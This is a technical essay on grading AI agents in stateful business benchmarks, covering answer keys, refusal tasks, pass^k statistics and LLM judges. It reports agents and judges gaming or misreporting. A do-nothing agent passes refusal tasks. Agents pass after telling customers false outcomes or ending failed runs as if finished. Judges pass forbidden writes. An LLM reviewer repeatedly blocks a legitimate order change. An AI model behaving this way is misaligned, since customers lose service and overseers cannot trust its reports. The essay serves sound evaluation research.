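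AppWorld's unit tests pursue the same aim. According to Li, Ko and colleagues, they accept alternative solutions and also detect collateral changes.

### One order, four endings

An invented example shows where the rules differ. A customer has two orders and two cards, A and B. The customer paid for order 1 with card A and wants to return the order for a refund to that card, which the policy allows.

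| Order | Status | Refunded to | Delivery address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivered | (empty) | 12 Elm Street |
| 2 | pending | (empty) | 12 Elm Street |

In the goal state, order 1 has the status "refunded" and the entry "card A", and order 2 is unchanged. An assertion for this task in Agent-Diff's style would be:

```
diff_type:      updated
entity:         orders
where:          order = 1, status = "refunded", refunded_to = "card A"
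expected_count: 1
```

The table below shows how four possible endings are graded by exact match, by this assertion alone, and by the assertion together with a ban on unexplained changes.

| End state | Exact match | Assertion alone | Assertion, no unexplained changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 refunded to card A | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, but order 2 now has a new address | Fail | Pass | Fail |
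| Order 1 refunded to card B | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Nothing changed | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The assertion alone checks only order 1, so it misses the new address, which would send order 2 to the wrong house. It catches the refund to card B only because its author specified the card in `refunded_to`. Without that field, the same ending would pass under both assertion rules, since the change to order 1 would fit the assertion. An exact match doesn't require the author to anticipate such errors, but it would fail even the correct ending if the table had an `updated_at` column filled from a real clock.

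A builder who writes assertions should also decide whether to look for unexplained changes by row or by field. Suppose the agent changes the address on order 1 while refunding it. A row-level check would accept the new address because the updated row still fits the assertion, but a field-level check would reject it.

### When the right answer is to change nothing

Now suppose that order 1 is too old to return, so the agent should refuse and the goal state is the same as the starting state. An exact match correctly passes only an unchanged database. Assertions alone test nothing here, because the list of required changes is empty and any final state satisfies it, even one with a forbidden refund. Adding a ban on unexplained changes fixes this, so that only the unchanged database passes.

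A task with no assertions adds nothing to either sum in Agent-Diff's Score formula, so an agent that made the forbidden refund would lower its pass rate but not its Score.

Under either of the rules that work, an agent that read the policy and refused gets the same grade as one that did nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured the effect of this on τ-bench by testing a trivial agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), more than the 35.2% that gpt-4o averaged in the original experiments. On retail tasks, where fewer requests call for a refusal, it passed 6.0%. A second trivial agent, which output all the data it could, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, presumably because its output contained the required strings for some tasks that need no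 database write.

An airline score of 40% in 2024 was therefore weak evidence that an agent had any ability. A score of 80% is better evidence because an agent must complete many tasks that require a database write to reach it. A report of such a score should still include the do-nothing agent's score on the same tasks.

The do-nothing result comes from a wider audit. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. The checklist separates two questions. Task validity asks whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability under test, and outcome validity asks whether a positive grade really means success. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws of each kind. For graders that compare states, the checklist has three requirements:

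- the answer key includes every state that a successful agent could reach
- the grader checks parts of the state that the task should not affect, as well as those it should
- the goal state is complex enough that a trivial change cannot produce it

An agent that does nothing passes a refusal task when the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Benchmarks still need refusal tasks, because without them an agent that grants every request would do well. Li, Ko and colleagues require the grader of every ThinkingBox task to reject an agent that does nothing. Many of their tasks involve a support ticket whose status the agent has to set, so a correct refusal can also leave a record. Another remedy is to pair each refusal task with one in which the same request is allowed, and to count the pair only if the agent gets both right, so that an agent that does nothing fails every pair.

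### What a correct final state leaves out

τ-bench's reward cannot show whether the customer agreed to a write, as its designers admit. They defend it as fast to compute, faithful, and already hard for the models of the time. The last part of that defence has weakened since 2024. Once most agents reach the right records, whether they asked first is one of the few differences left between them.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-turn function calling, checks the log for the confirmation and counts a destructive call as confirmed only if a "yes" came before it in the same turn. Across nine models, agents asked questions mostly to get missing details and rarely to get permission. The check needs no judge model, so a builder of a stateful benchmark could easily add something similar.

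The final database also doesn't show whether the agent followed some other rules. If a caller gives an order number and the agent refunds the order without checking who is calling, the database looks the same as if the agent had checked. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline domain by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8% to 17% of the tool calls that changed data broke the policy even when the final state matched the goal state.

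Comparing the starting and final database states also misses anything the agent did and then undid. If the agent cancels the wrong order, notices the mistake and restores the order, the two states differ by at most a timestamp. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the business. A shop might not mind, but a customer who received a cancellation e-mail probably would.

The agent can also tell the customer something false. On the 477 ThinkingBox tasks that have no question about the reply, an agent can make the correct refund, tell the customer that it refused, and pass. Li, Ko and colleagues deliberately left these replies ungraded because a language model would have to judge every one, and its verdicts vary. They preferred a grade that is always the same for the same records. τ-bench's required strings catch some false replies, but "You will not get $54.04 back" still passes the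 string check because it contains the required figure. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark builders to handle such negations and to make sure that an agent cannot pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer.

Guesses can also produce the right records. Suppose a customer has two cards and the agent picks one without asking. If it picks at random, it passes half of its attempts, and it passes four in a row only about 6% of the time, so repeated runs expose the guessing. A fixed habit, such as always choosing the first card on file, is harder to detect because it succeeds every time on the tasks it fits. To detect such habits, a benchmark builder can include tasks in which the usual default is wrong.

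### Tests that never score the question

The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gave agents a reason to guess. Liu and Han (2026) examined its 800 items in *Asking Earns Nothing*. In each item, the user is a script that delivers its lines in order and never answers a question. In half of the items, the builders removed something from one turn, either a value the user should have stated or a function the agent needs. Under BFCL's own task definition, the agent should ask for the missing piece, or at least reply in words, and make no call. The script supplies the missing piece on the next turn.

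The software grades each turn by comparing the agent's simulated world with the one that the reference calls produce. When a request lacks something the agent needs, the reference has no calls for that turn, so the software skips it. Suppose the user asks to buy shares without naming the company. One agent asks which company, and another guesses a ticker symbol and places the order. The software grades neither action on that turn, and it penalizes the guess only if a later comparison finds a wrong order. If the first agent asks another question on the next turn to confirm the ticker, it fails the whole item, because the script has no reply and the turn ends without a call.

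BFCL once checked this turn, but its maintainers removed the check eight days later and said they would test whether the model performs correctly once it has the information. That is a reasonable test of execution, but it does not measure whether an agent stops to ask when it should.

Liu and Han found that the benchmark already contains what it needs to measure that. Each incomplete item has a complete twin, identical except for the missing piece. They kept 223 pairs in which the reference makes a write on the turn in question, and scored only whether the agent attempted one there:

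```
decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete turns on which the agent attempts a write
                       + share of incomplete turns on which it attempts none)
```

An agent that always acts or always asks has a decision accuracy of 50%. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had the highest of seven models, at 80.7%. It attempted a write on 83.4% of the complete turns and attempted none on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. On the same incomplete items, it ranked sixth by the official score, at 32.7%. The official leader, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 58.7% and had a decision accuracy of 77.1%. The confidence intervals of the two decision accuracies overlap, so the study does not establish that gpt-5.4 is better at knowing when to ask, but it does establish that Qwen3.6-27B's 26-point official lead reflects something other than skill at knowing when to ask.

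A prompt experiment by Liu and Han suggests that tuning an agent to this leaderboard would train it to act without asking. They added one line telling gpt-5.4 not to ask and to act directly. On items with a missing value, the model then attempted a write on 22.8% of incomplete turns, up from 11.4%, and its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Its decision accuracy did not change detectably. The opposite instruction, given to Google's gemma-4-31B-it, raised decision accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered the official score in three of the four categories.

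τ-bench avoids the worst of this because its simulated user answers questions. A question still earns nothing by itself, however. Any benchmark that makes incomplete versions of its tasks could score the pairs in the same way.

### Valid outcomes that the key rejects

Graders can also fail good work. If Mei has a gift card on file, a refund to it would follow the policy and still fail. Free text causes the same problem, because an exact match would accept at most one of two equally good but differently worded notes closing a support ticket. BFCL's step-by-step comparison is even stricter. Liu and Han point out that an agent can fail by writing a value in another notation or by finishing a piece of work one turn early.

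τ-bench and ThinkingBox give the same defence, that their tasks are written to have only one right outcome. Yao and colleagues argue that a simple comparison can then replace slow and subjective human judgement. This works if each task does have only one right outcome, but it narrows what the benchmark covers. Li, Ko and colleagues say that their tasks leave out any workflow with several defensible resolutions. Deciding how much to compensate an angry customer is ordinary service work, but a benchmark that accepts one final state per task cannot include it unless the policy fixes the amount.

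Assertions allow more freedom because the task author can check only the fields that matter. A ban on unexplained changes removes some of that freedom. If an agent creates a sensible extra folder while filing a document, it fails the task unless the author foresaw the folder. Zhu and colleagues ask for an answer key that includes every state a successful agent could reach, which is practical for two refund methods but not for every possible folder. I would still keep the ban for most business records, because a missed side effect can harm a customer who never contacted the agent, while a wrongly failed episode only requires the builder to review it.

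### Four evaluators and two human readers

A company that deploys an agent usually has no answer key for its real conversations, so it often has a language model read each transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Im tested whether such a judge can stand in for final-state grading. The study used 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and two agents, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

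Im scored every episode in four ways. Native scoring is the benchmark's own comparison with the answer key. An LLM judge, gpt-4.1-mini, read the transcript and tool calls, and in a second version it also received the policy. The boundary evaluator, a rule that uses no model, checks whether the task called for any write and whether one occurred.

Im and a colleague from the same organisation then labelled 120 of the episodes without knowing the evaluators' verdicts or the answer key. They judged separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it made the right choice about writing to the database. The sample over-represented some kinds of episode, so Im weighted the results to estimate the rates for all 2,160.

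| Evaluator | Agrees with the human label on task correctness | Passes an episode that people failed | Fails an episode that people passed | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 |
| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 11 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 |

The two middle columns are shares of all episodes. The last column covers 11 labelled episodes in which the agent made a write it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against the policy. These conversations often ended politely, and the judge passed all of them.

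The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. Running the judge again would not have revealed this leniency.

Native scoring came closest to the human labels but disagreed with them on nearly one episode in five. It failed work that people accepted more often than it passed work that they rejected. It failed 9 of the 55 labelled episodes that the annotators found right in all three respects. Wrong answer keys may explain some of these failures, and valid but unforeseen outcomes may explain others.

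On policy compliance, native scoring agreed with the annotators 65.3% of the time. Calling every episode compliant would have agreed 68.8% of the time, so a matching final state gave almost no information about compliance here. The human labels are also least reliable for compliance. Even after the annotators met to align their criteria, they agreed on 74% of episodes, not much more than expected by chance given how often both answered "compliant".

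A stronger judge helped but still made many errors. When gpt-5.6 Sol was given the full transcripts without the policy, it agreed with people on task correctness 73.7% of the time and accepted 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it rejected all 11 but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as incorrect. The study did not test the newest models, which may judge better. The boundary evaluator, which needs only one yes-or-no fact per task, did about as well as Sol did without the policy. But it cannot distinguish a refund to card A from a refund to card B, so it can supplement a comparison of records but not replace one.

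Im also had gpt-4.1-mini review each write before the agent could make it, and found no significant reduction in forbidden writes. In one retail episode, the reviewer rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order was pending. The software had cut each message to its first 800 characters, and the status began at character 950.

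## Repeated runs and the uncertainty of a score

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task and report one of two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks, and both equal the ordinary average score when k = 1.

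Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where unit tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time.

### Estimating both measures

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The standard estimates for that task are:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
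pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is 0 if b is larger than a. pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one success.

For k = 2, four runs of a task form six pairs. If three of the runs succeed, three pairs contain two successes, and the other three contain one success and the failure. So pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5, and pass@2 is 1, because every pair contains at least one success.

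Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true values over many sets of four runs, but the estimate from a single set can still be wrong. If the agent's true success rate on this task is 75%, its true pass@2 is 0.94, not 1.

A common shortcut for estimating pass^k, raising c/n to the power k, is biased upwards. For example, a fair coin has a 0.25 chance of landing heads twice in a row. If we estimate that chance from two tosses, the shortcut gives 1 after two heads, 0.25 after one and 0 after none, which averages 0.375 over many repetitions.

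Another mistake is to raise the average score of a whole benchmark to the power k. Take an agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest:

```
pass^1 = ½ × 1  + ½ × 0.5  = 0.75
pass^4 = ½ × 1⁴ + ½ × 0.5⁴ = 0.53
0.75⁴                      = 0.32
```

The 0.32 would be correct only if the agent had a 75% chance of success on every task. It is, however, the probability that the agent would complete four randomly drawn tasks without a failure.

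Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates a pass^3 of 42% from a 75% success rate, and describes pass^k as falling to 0% by the tenth trial. This arithmetic holds for a single task, but not always for an average across tasks. The agent above also averages 75%, yet its pass^3 is 56% and its pass^k never drops below 50%. τ-bench's first results had a similar pattern. In 2024, gpt-4o averaged 61% on the retail tasks and its pass^8 was just under 25%. Since 0.61⁸ is only 2%, it must have passed some tasks nearly every time.

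### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

ThinkingBox seems to include the largest published repeated-run experiment on a stateful benchmark of business work. Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of the benchmark's 507 tasks, or 10,140 episodes per model. GPT-5.4-mini played the user in every episode. Each episode began in a fresh session with the same records and passed only if the final records were correct.

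| Model | Average score | At least one pass in 20 | Reported pass^20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
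| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score, but Astra's results are much more consistent across runs. Astra passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time. Kimi-K3 passed only 68 every time, but it solved 94% of the tasks at least once, all except 31. A company that knew which kinds of request Astra fails could send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. With Kimi-K3, the company could reach the 94% only by running each request many times and recognising a good outcome.

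The reported pass^20 figures should be read with care because Li, Ko and colleagues used the biased shortcut, which gives a task with 19 passes out of 20 a value of 0.36, where the unbiased estimate gives 0. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure and so separates models poorly on hard tasks. However, Claude Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 tasks out of 507, so that entry appears to be a strict count of tasks passed on all twenty runs. Qwen3.8-27B passed 7.5% of the tasks on all twenty runs, although its reported figure is 10.93%. GPT-5.4's strict figure is 25.25%, the figure in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. A better remedy is to choose a k well below the number of runs. For example, twenty runs give an unbiased estimate of pass^5 in which a task with one failure counts for 0.75.

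A requirement of twenty successes in a row is also sensitive to faults in the benchmark. If a confused simulated user or a lost connection spoils 1% of runs, an agent that never makes a mistake will pass all twenty runs on only about 82% of tasks. ThinkingBox counts system errors as failures. Its simulated user also sometimes makes claims that its instructions don't support. Two judge models flagged 6.3% of 19,390 user messages for this, and two human reviewers each confirmed about half of the 60 flagged messages they checked. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 24% with GPT-5.2, so this noise may not affect all agents equally.

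In 85% of failed runs, the agent ended with a completion marker and a reply that contained no question, so the run looked finished. In Microsoft's example, an agent tells a hotel guest that the booking now includes a request for a quiet room, but the field for special requests is still empty. The 12 models whose failures Microsoft examined passed about a third of their runs. Even if every successful run also looked finished, at least 62% of the runs that looked finished had failed.

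The transcripts do often contain an earlier warning. Li, Ko and colleagues used fixed rules to sort each failure into one of four categories. On average across 14 models, 80% of failures included a tool error, a failed precondition or a fruitless lookup from which the agent never recovered. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share was 96% to 97%. The rules check for such errors first, so this category also includes runs that went wrong in other ways. The percentages therefore don't show what caused the failures.

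### Few tasks and random runs

Chance affects an average score in two ways. The agent may be lucky on a particular run, and the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit it.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much chance affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. They collected 60,000 runs with three models and two agent harnesses. A score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The standard deviation would be nearly 5 points on a 50-task benchmark if results on each task varied as much between runs.

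Repetition reduces this part of the uncertainty. The formula that Li, Ko and colleagues use shows why it leaves the other part alone. For M tasks with N runs each:

```
variance of the average score = (B + W / N) / M
```

B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on one task. Increasing the number of runs, N, shrinks W/N, but only increasing the number of tasks, M, shrinks B/M.

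For the agent that always passes half of the tasks and passes each of the others half the time, B is 0.0625 and W is 0.125. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Episodes | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 4.3 points |
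| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.1 points |

One run of 200 tasks gives a more precise average score than any number of runs of 50 tasks. A benchmark builder still has to repeat tasks to measure pass^k or to learn which tasks an agent handles reliably.

ThinkingBox's error bars show the limit of repeating runs. Li, Ko and colleagues computed them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 507 tasks with replacement from the benchmark's 507 and keeps all 20 runs of each task drawn. Even after 10,140 episodes, Claude Opus 5's 95% interval is 62.8% to 70.2%. Variation between runs alone would give a standard error of at most about 0.3 points, so nearly all of the total standard error of 1.9 points comes from the choice of tasks.

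This interval covers how far the score might move with another 507 tasks of the same kind. Anyone interested only in these exact tasks can ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The interval is too narrow for a company that wants to know about its own customers' requests, because Li, Ko and colleagues do not claim that their tasks are a representative sample of business work.

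Scores for a single domain rest on about 100 tasks, so their standard errors are roughly twice as large. On hotel bookings, GPT-5.4 scored 68% and Claude Opus 5 scored 50%, a gap of 18 points with a standard error of 5.6. In retail, Kimi-K3 leads Claude Opus 5 by 1.5 points with a standard error of 4.7, so it is unclear which model is better. Some differences between one model's domain scores are too large to leave their order in doubt. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 69% on retail and 8% on car insurance.

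Error bars can also help show when a score has changed for reasons other than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.91% in Microsoft's post on the first 12 models and 32.09% in the later paper on 18 models, with 20 runs per task both times. If the tasks were the same, random variation between runs would give this 5.82-point difference a standard error of at most 0.7 points. The tasks, the software or the service that supplied the model must therefore have changed in between.

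### Comparing 48 passes with 45

Suppose agent A passes 48 of 50 tasks (96%) and agent B passes 45 (90%), with one run per task. Wilson's method, which works better near 100% than adding and subtracting two standard errors, gives 95% intervals of 87% to 99% for A and 79% to 96% for B. If the agents were equally good and failed seven times between them, a gap of three or more failures in either direction would occur about 44% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that A is better.

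Both agents attempted the same tasks, though, so they can be compared task by task. Only tasks that one agent passed and the other failed help show which is better. The evidence for A is strongest if B failed the same two tasks as A and three more, so that all three disagreements favour A. Equal agents would split three disagreements this unevenly 25% of the time, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way (2 × (½)³). If the agents failed entirely different tasks, the disagreements split five to two in A's favour, and equal agents would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

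So pairing lowers the standard error of the gap from 5.1 points to 3.4 in the best case and does not help in the worst. To reach the usual 5% significance threshold with single runs, A would need to pass at least six tasks that B fails, and fail none that B passes. With A passing 48 tasks, B would have to pass 42 or fewer.

An evaluator can combine repeated runs with pairing by subtracting B's success rate from A's on each task and computing the standard error from the spread of the 50 differences. A task that is hard for both agents then no longer adds uncertainty. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 2.1 points, and an average gap of 6 points would be good evidence. Readers can make this comparison themselves only if the benchmark publishes results for each task.

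### What the Princeton study measures

Two agents can pass the same number of runs, yet one may be harder to work with, for example because its costs vary widely or because it is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes twelve measures of such properties. The study first appeared in February 2026, and its later conference version covers 15 models.

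| Group | Properties measured | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost and time | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, with changed data formats and tool names, and with reworded instructions | Each accuracy divided by the normal one, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration (does 80% confidence mean 80% success?), discrimination (is confidence higher on successes than on failures?), and the Brier score, which combines them | The agent rates its confidence after finishing |
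| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and severity of the violations | A language model judges the transcript |

Outcome consistency on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, five passes score 1, four score 0.36, and zero passes also score 1. An agent that always fails a task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, although its pass^k is 0. Rabanser and colleagues defend this by arguing that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to debug and guard against than failures that occur on different tasks from run to run.

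The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety is kept separate because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The researchers ran the 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks whose answer keys had passed an earlier audit. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

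Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, though less than accuracy did, and barely improved on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low to middling for all models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. They differed much more in how well they handled reworded requests, which matters in practice because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

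Recent models are noticeably better calibrated. On τ-bench, their discrimination also improved, which makes their confidence more useful for deciding which cases a person should check. The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

With only 26 tasks, small differences between models' scores on τ-bench are weak evidence that one model is better. An agent with an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 8 points from a single run per task, and extra runs remove only part of it. Rabanser and colleagues used one agent harness for each benchmark and note that other harnesses might give different profiles. Their safety results also depend on a language model to judge the transcripts, and in the study of four evaluators, a language-model judge passed every forbidden write. The true number of violations could therefore be higher than Rabanser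 and colleagues reported.

Reliability appears to lag behind accuracy partly because of how consistency is calculated. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent by definition. Critics could argue that working on accuracy is enough, since a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues answer that agents are far from perfect, and that of two equally accurate agents, one may fail predictably and the other at random. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a clear example on ThinkingBox.

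### Choosing a measure, and when to retry

The average score is the right one for estimating how many customers an agent will fail. An agent that succeeds on 95% of a shop's requests fails about 50 in every 1,000, whether it always fails one kind of request or occasionally fails all kinds. pass^k shows whether the shop can depend on the agent for a given kind of request, which matters most when the agent acts without review. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, yet unacceptable on its own.

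pass@k suits fewer uses. In Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, an engineer at Amazon Web Services objects that a large enough k makes any agent look good. A 20-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one chosen number has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker accepts retries where the tasks are simple, the evaluators are reliable and no human is waiting in the loop. Anthropic is more permissive and recommends pass@k for any tool where one success is enough.

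The benefit of retrying then depends on the check that decides when to stop. Suppose an agent passes half of its attempts and a program reruns it until a run ends cleanly. If all successful runs end cleanly and so do 85% of failed runs, as on ThinkingBox, the accepted run is correct only 54% of the time (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85)), however many retries the program allows. Without an answer key or a much better check, a company cannot get the 89% that Qwen3.8-27B reaches in twenty attempts.

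Pass@k also applies to a live database only if failed attempts can be undone. Benchmarks restore the records before every attempt, but a business may not be able to. If an agent exchanges Mei's pet bed and chair when it should have returned the bottle, the shop has no tool that would let a second attempt fix the mistake. A sent e-mail or a payment to a stranger's card can also be impossible to reverse. Retries are reasonable when the agent works on a copy of the records and a reliable check approves the changes before they go live, or when the business can cancel a bad change before it affects anyone.

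## Finding faults in answer keys and evaluation software

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of chance on an agent's score, but it doesn't correct errors in the benchmark. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly will fail every run. Evaluation software can also make the same error on every run, such as skipping certain episodes or counting a cost twice. An auditor has to check both the tasks and the software, and their faults appear in different ways.

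### Wrong keys in τ-bench

Research at Amazon on why agents fail led to a detailed audit of τ-bench's tasks. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared runs by three models with successful runs of the same tasks. Each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 87% to 96% on airline tasks and by 55% to 92% on retail tasks. Each extra or missing read cut the odds by only 1% to 19%. Part of this difference arises because the grading rule compares databases and ignores reads, which is also why an auditor should check the writes in an answer key first.

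Cuadron and colleagues then reviewed all 165 tasks by hand. They estimate that faults limited scores to about 70% on airline and 92% on retail, so a correct agent would fail about 15 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks. They also found 31 airline and 53 retail instructions that left out a necessary detail. In some, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one.

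One of the wrong keys concerns Mei Davis's order, in a different task from the one described earlier:

```
exchange_delivered_order_items(
    order_id="#W2890441",
    item_ids=["8069050545"],
    new_item_ids=["8069050545"],
    payment_method_id="credit_card_1061405")
```

This call exchanges an item for itself, but the policy only allows exchanges for a different version of the product. The corrected key uses item 3609437808 as the replacement. The keys for an e-reader task and a boots task contained the same mistake, so a script that checks for identical item numbers would have found all three errors.

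The answer key for one airline task contains a fault that a script would probably miss. A customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. When several strong agents reach the same end state and it differs from the one in the key, that is a sign of this kind of fault.

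Required strings can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key required the string "1628". The agent had made all five expected tool calls and its database matched the goal state, so only the message check failed. When capable agents repeatedly fail only that check, the auditor should recalculate the expected figure.

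Other keys are correct but incomplete. In one airline task, the customer books a flight and the key accepts only a booking without checked bags, although a booking with three free bags would also follow the policy. An agent may pass such a task on one run and fail it on the next, even though both results are defensible.

The SABER appendix lists 24 airline and 18 retail corrections, but some cannot affect a grade because they don't change the final database. One removes an unnecessary calculator call from an answer key, and another allows the agent to cancel two separate orders in either sequence.

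At least one correction to an answer key is doubtful. In that task, a customer says that someone approved a cancellation by phone. The revised key has the agent cancel the reservation without a tool call to check the claim. The original key left the reservation unchanged, which may have been right. A second person should therefore review corrections as well as original keys.

### How wrong keys limit a score

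If 10% of the keys are wrong and correct work never matches them, an agent that is always right scores 90%. For other agents, let w be the share of tasks with wrong keys, s the agent's success rate on the sound tasks, and q the rate at which its work happens to match a wrong key:

```
score = (1 − w) × s + w × q
```

Suppose 30% of tasks have wrong keys (w = 0.3), roughly the airline figure, and agents never pass those tasks (q = 0). An agent that succeeds on 95% of the sound tasks then scores 66.5%, and one that succeeds on 85% of them scores 59.5%. The difference between them shrinks from 10 points to 7, while the random variation from a small set of tasks is as large as before, so wrong keys make strong agents harder to tell apart.

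Ambiguous tasks have a milder effect on the average score. Suppose 10% of the tasks have two valid outcomes, the answer key accepts only one, and an otherwise correct agent picks between them at random. Its average score is 95%, but its pass^4 is 90.6%, because on those tasks it rarely picks the accepted outcome four times in a row. A reader might mistake the difference for unreliability in the agent.

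Wrong keys can also reverse a ranking, because an agent gets credit for making the same mistake as the key. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. Agent A succeeds on 95% of the tasks with correct keys and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 85.5%. Agent B succeeds on only 90% of the tasks with correct keys, but it gives compensation freely and matches half of the wrong keys, so it scores 86%.

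A score clearly above the ceiling is a warning, because the agent must have matched some wrong answer keys, perhaps by breaking the policy or by having seen the keys before.

### Repairing tasks or dropping them

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, extended the unclear instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. They ran three models on both versions and averaged three runs:

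| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last place to first and gained almost 34 points. If wrong answer keys blocked 15 of the 50 tasks, correcting them could add at most 30 points, so clearer instructions or chance must account for the rest. With only 50 tasks, GPT-5's 7-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but its 20-point lead over Qwen3 probably isn't.

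Faulty tasks can also mislead developers about whether a change to an agent works. SABER, for example, is a program around the agent that asks the user to confirm each write, reminds the agent of the rules and shortens the conversation history. It raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Qwen3 gained more on the corrected tasks, with an increase of 19.7 points compared with 14.0 on the original ones.

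Princeton's HAL team dropped the faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them. Its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page covers 26 of the 50 tasks, the same subset that Rabanser and colleagues used in their reliability study. The other 24 have problems such as wrong passenger details, answer-key values of the wrong data type, or past dates that make the request impossible. The best accuracy is 83.1% on the clean subset and 58.8% on all 50 tasks, which are reported on the *τ-bench (airline, original)* page.

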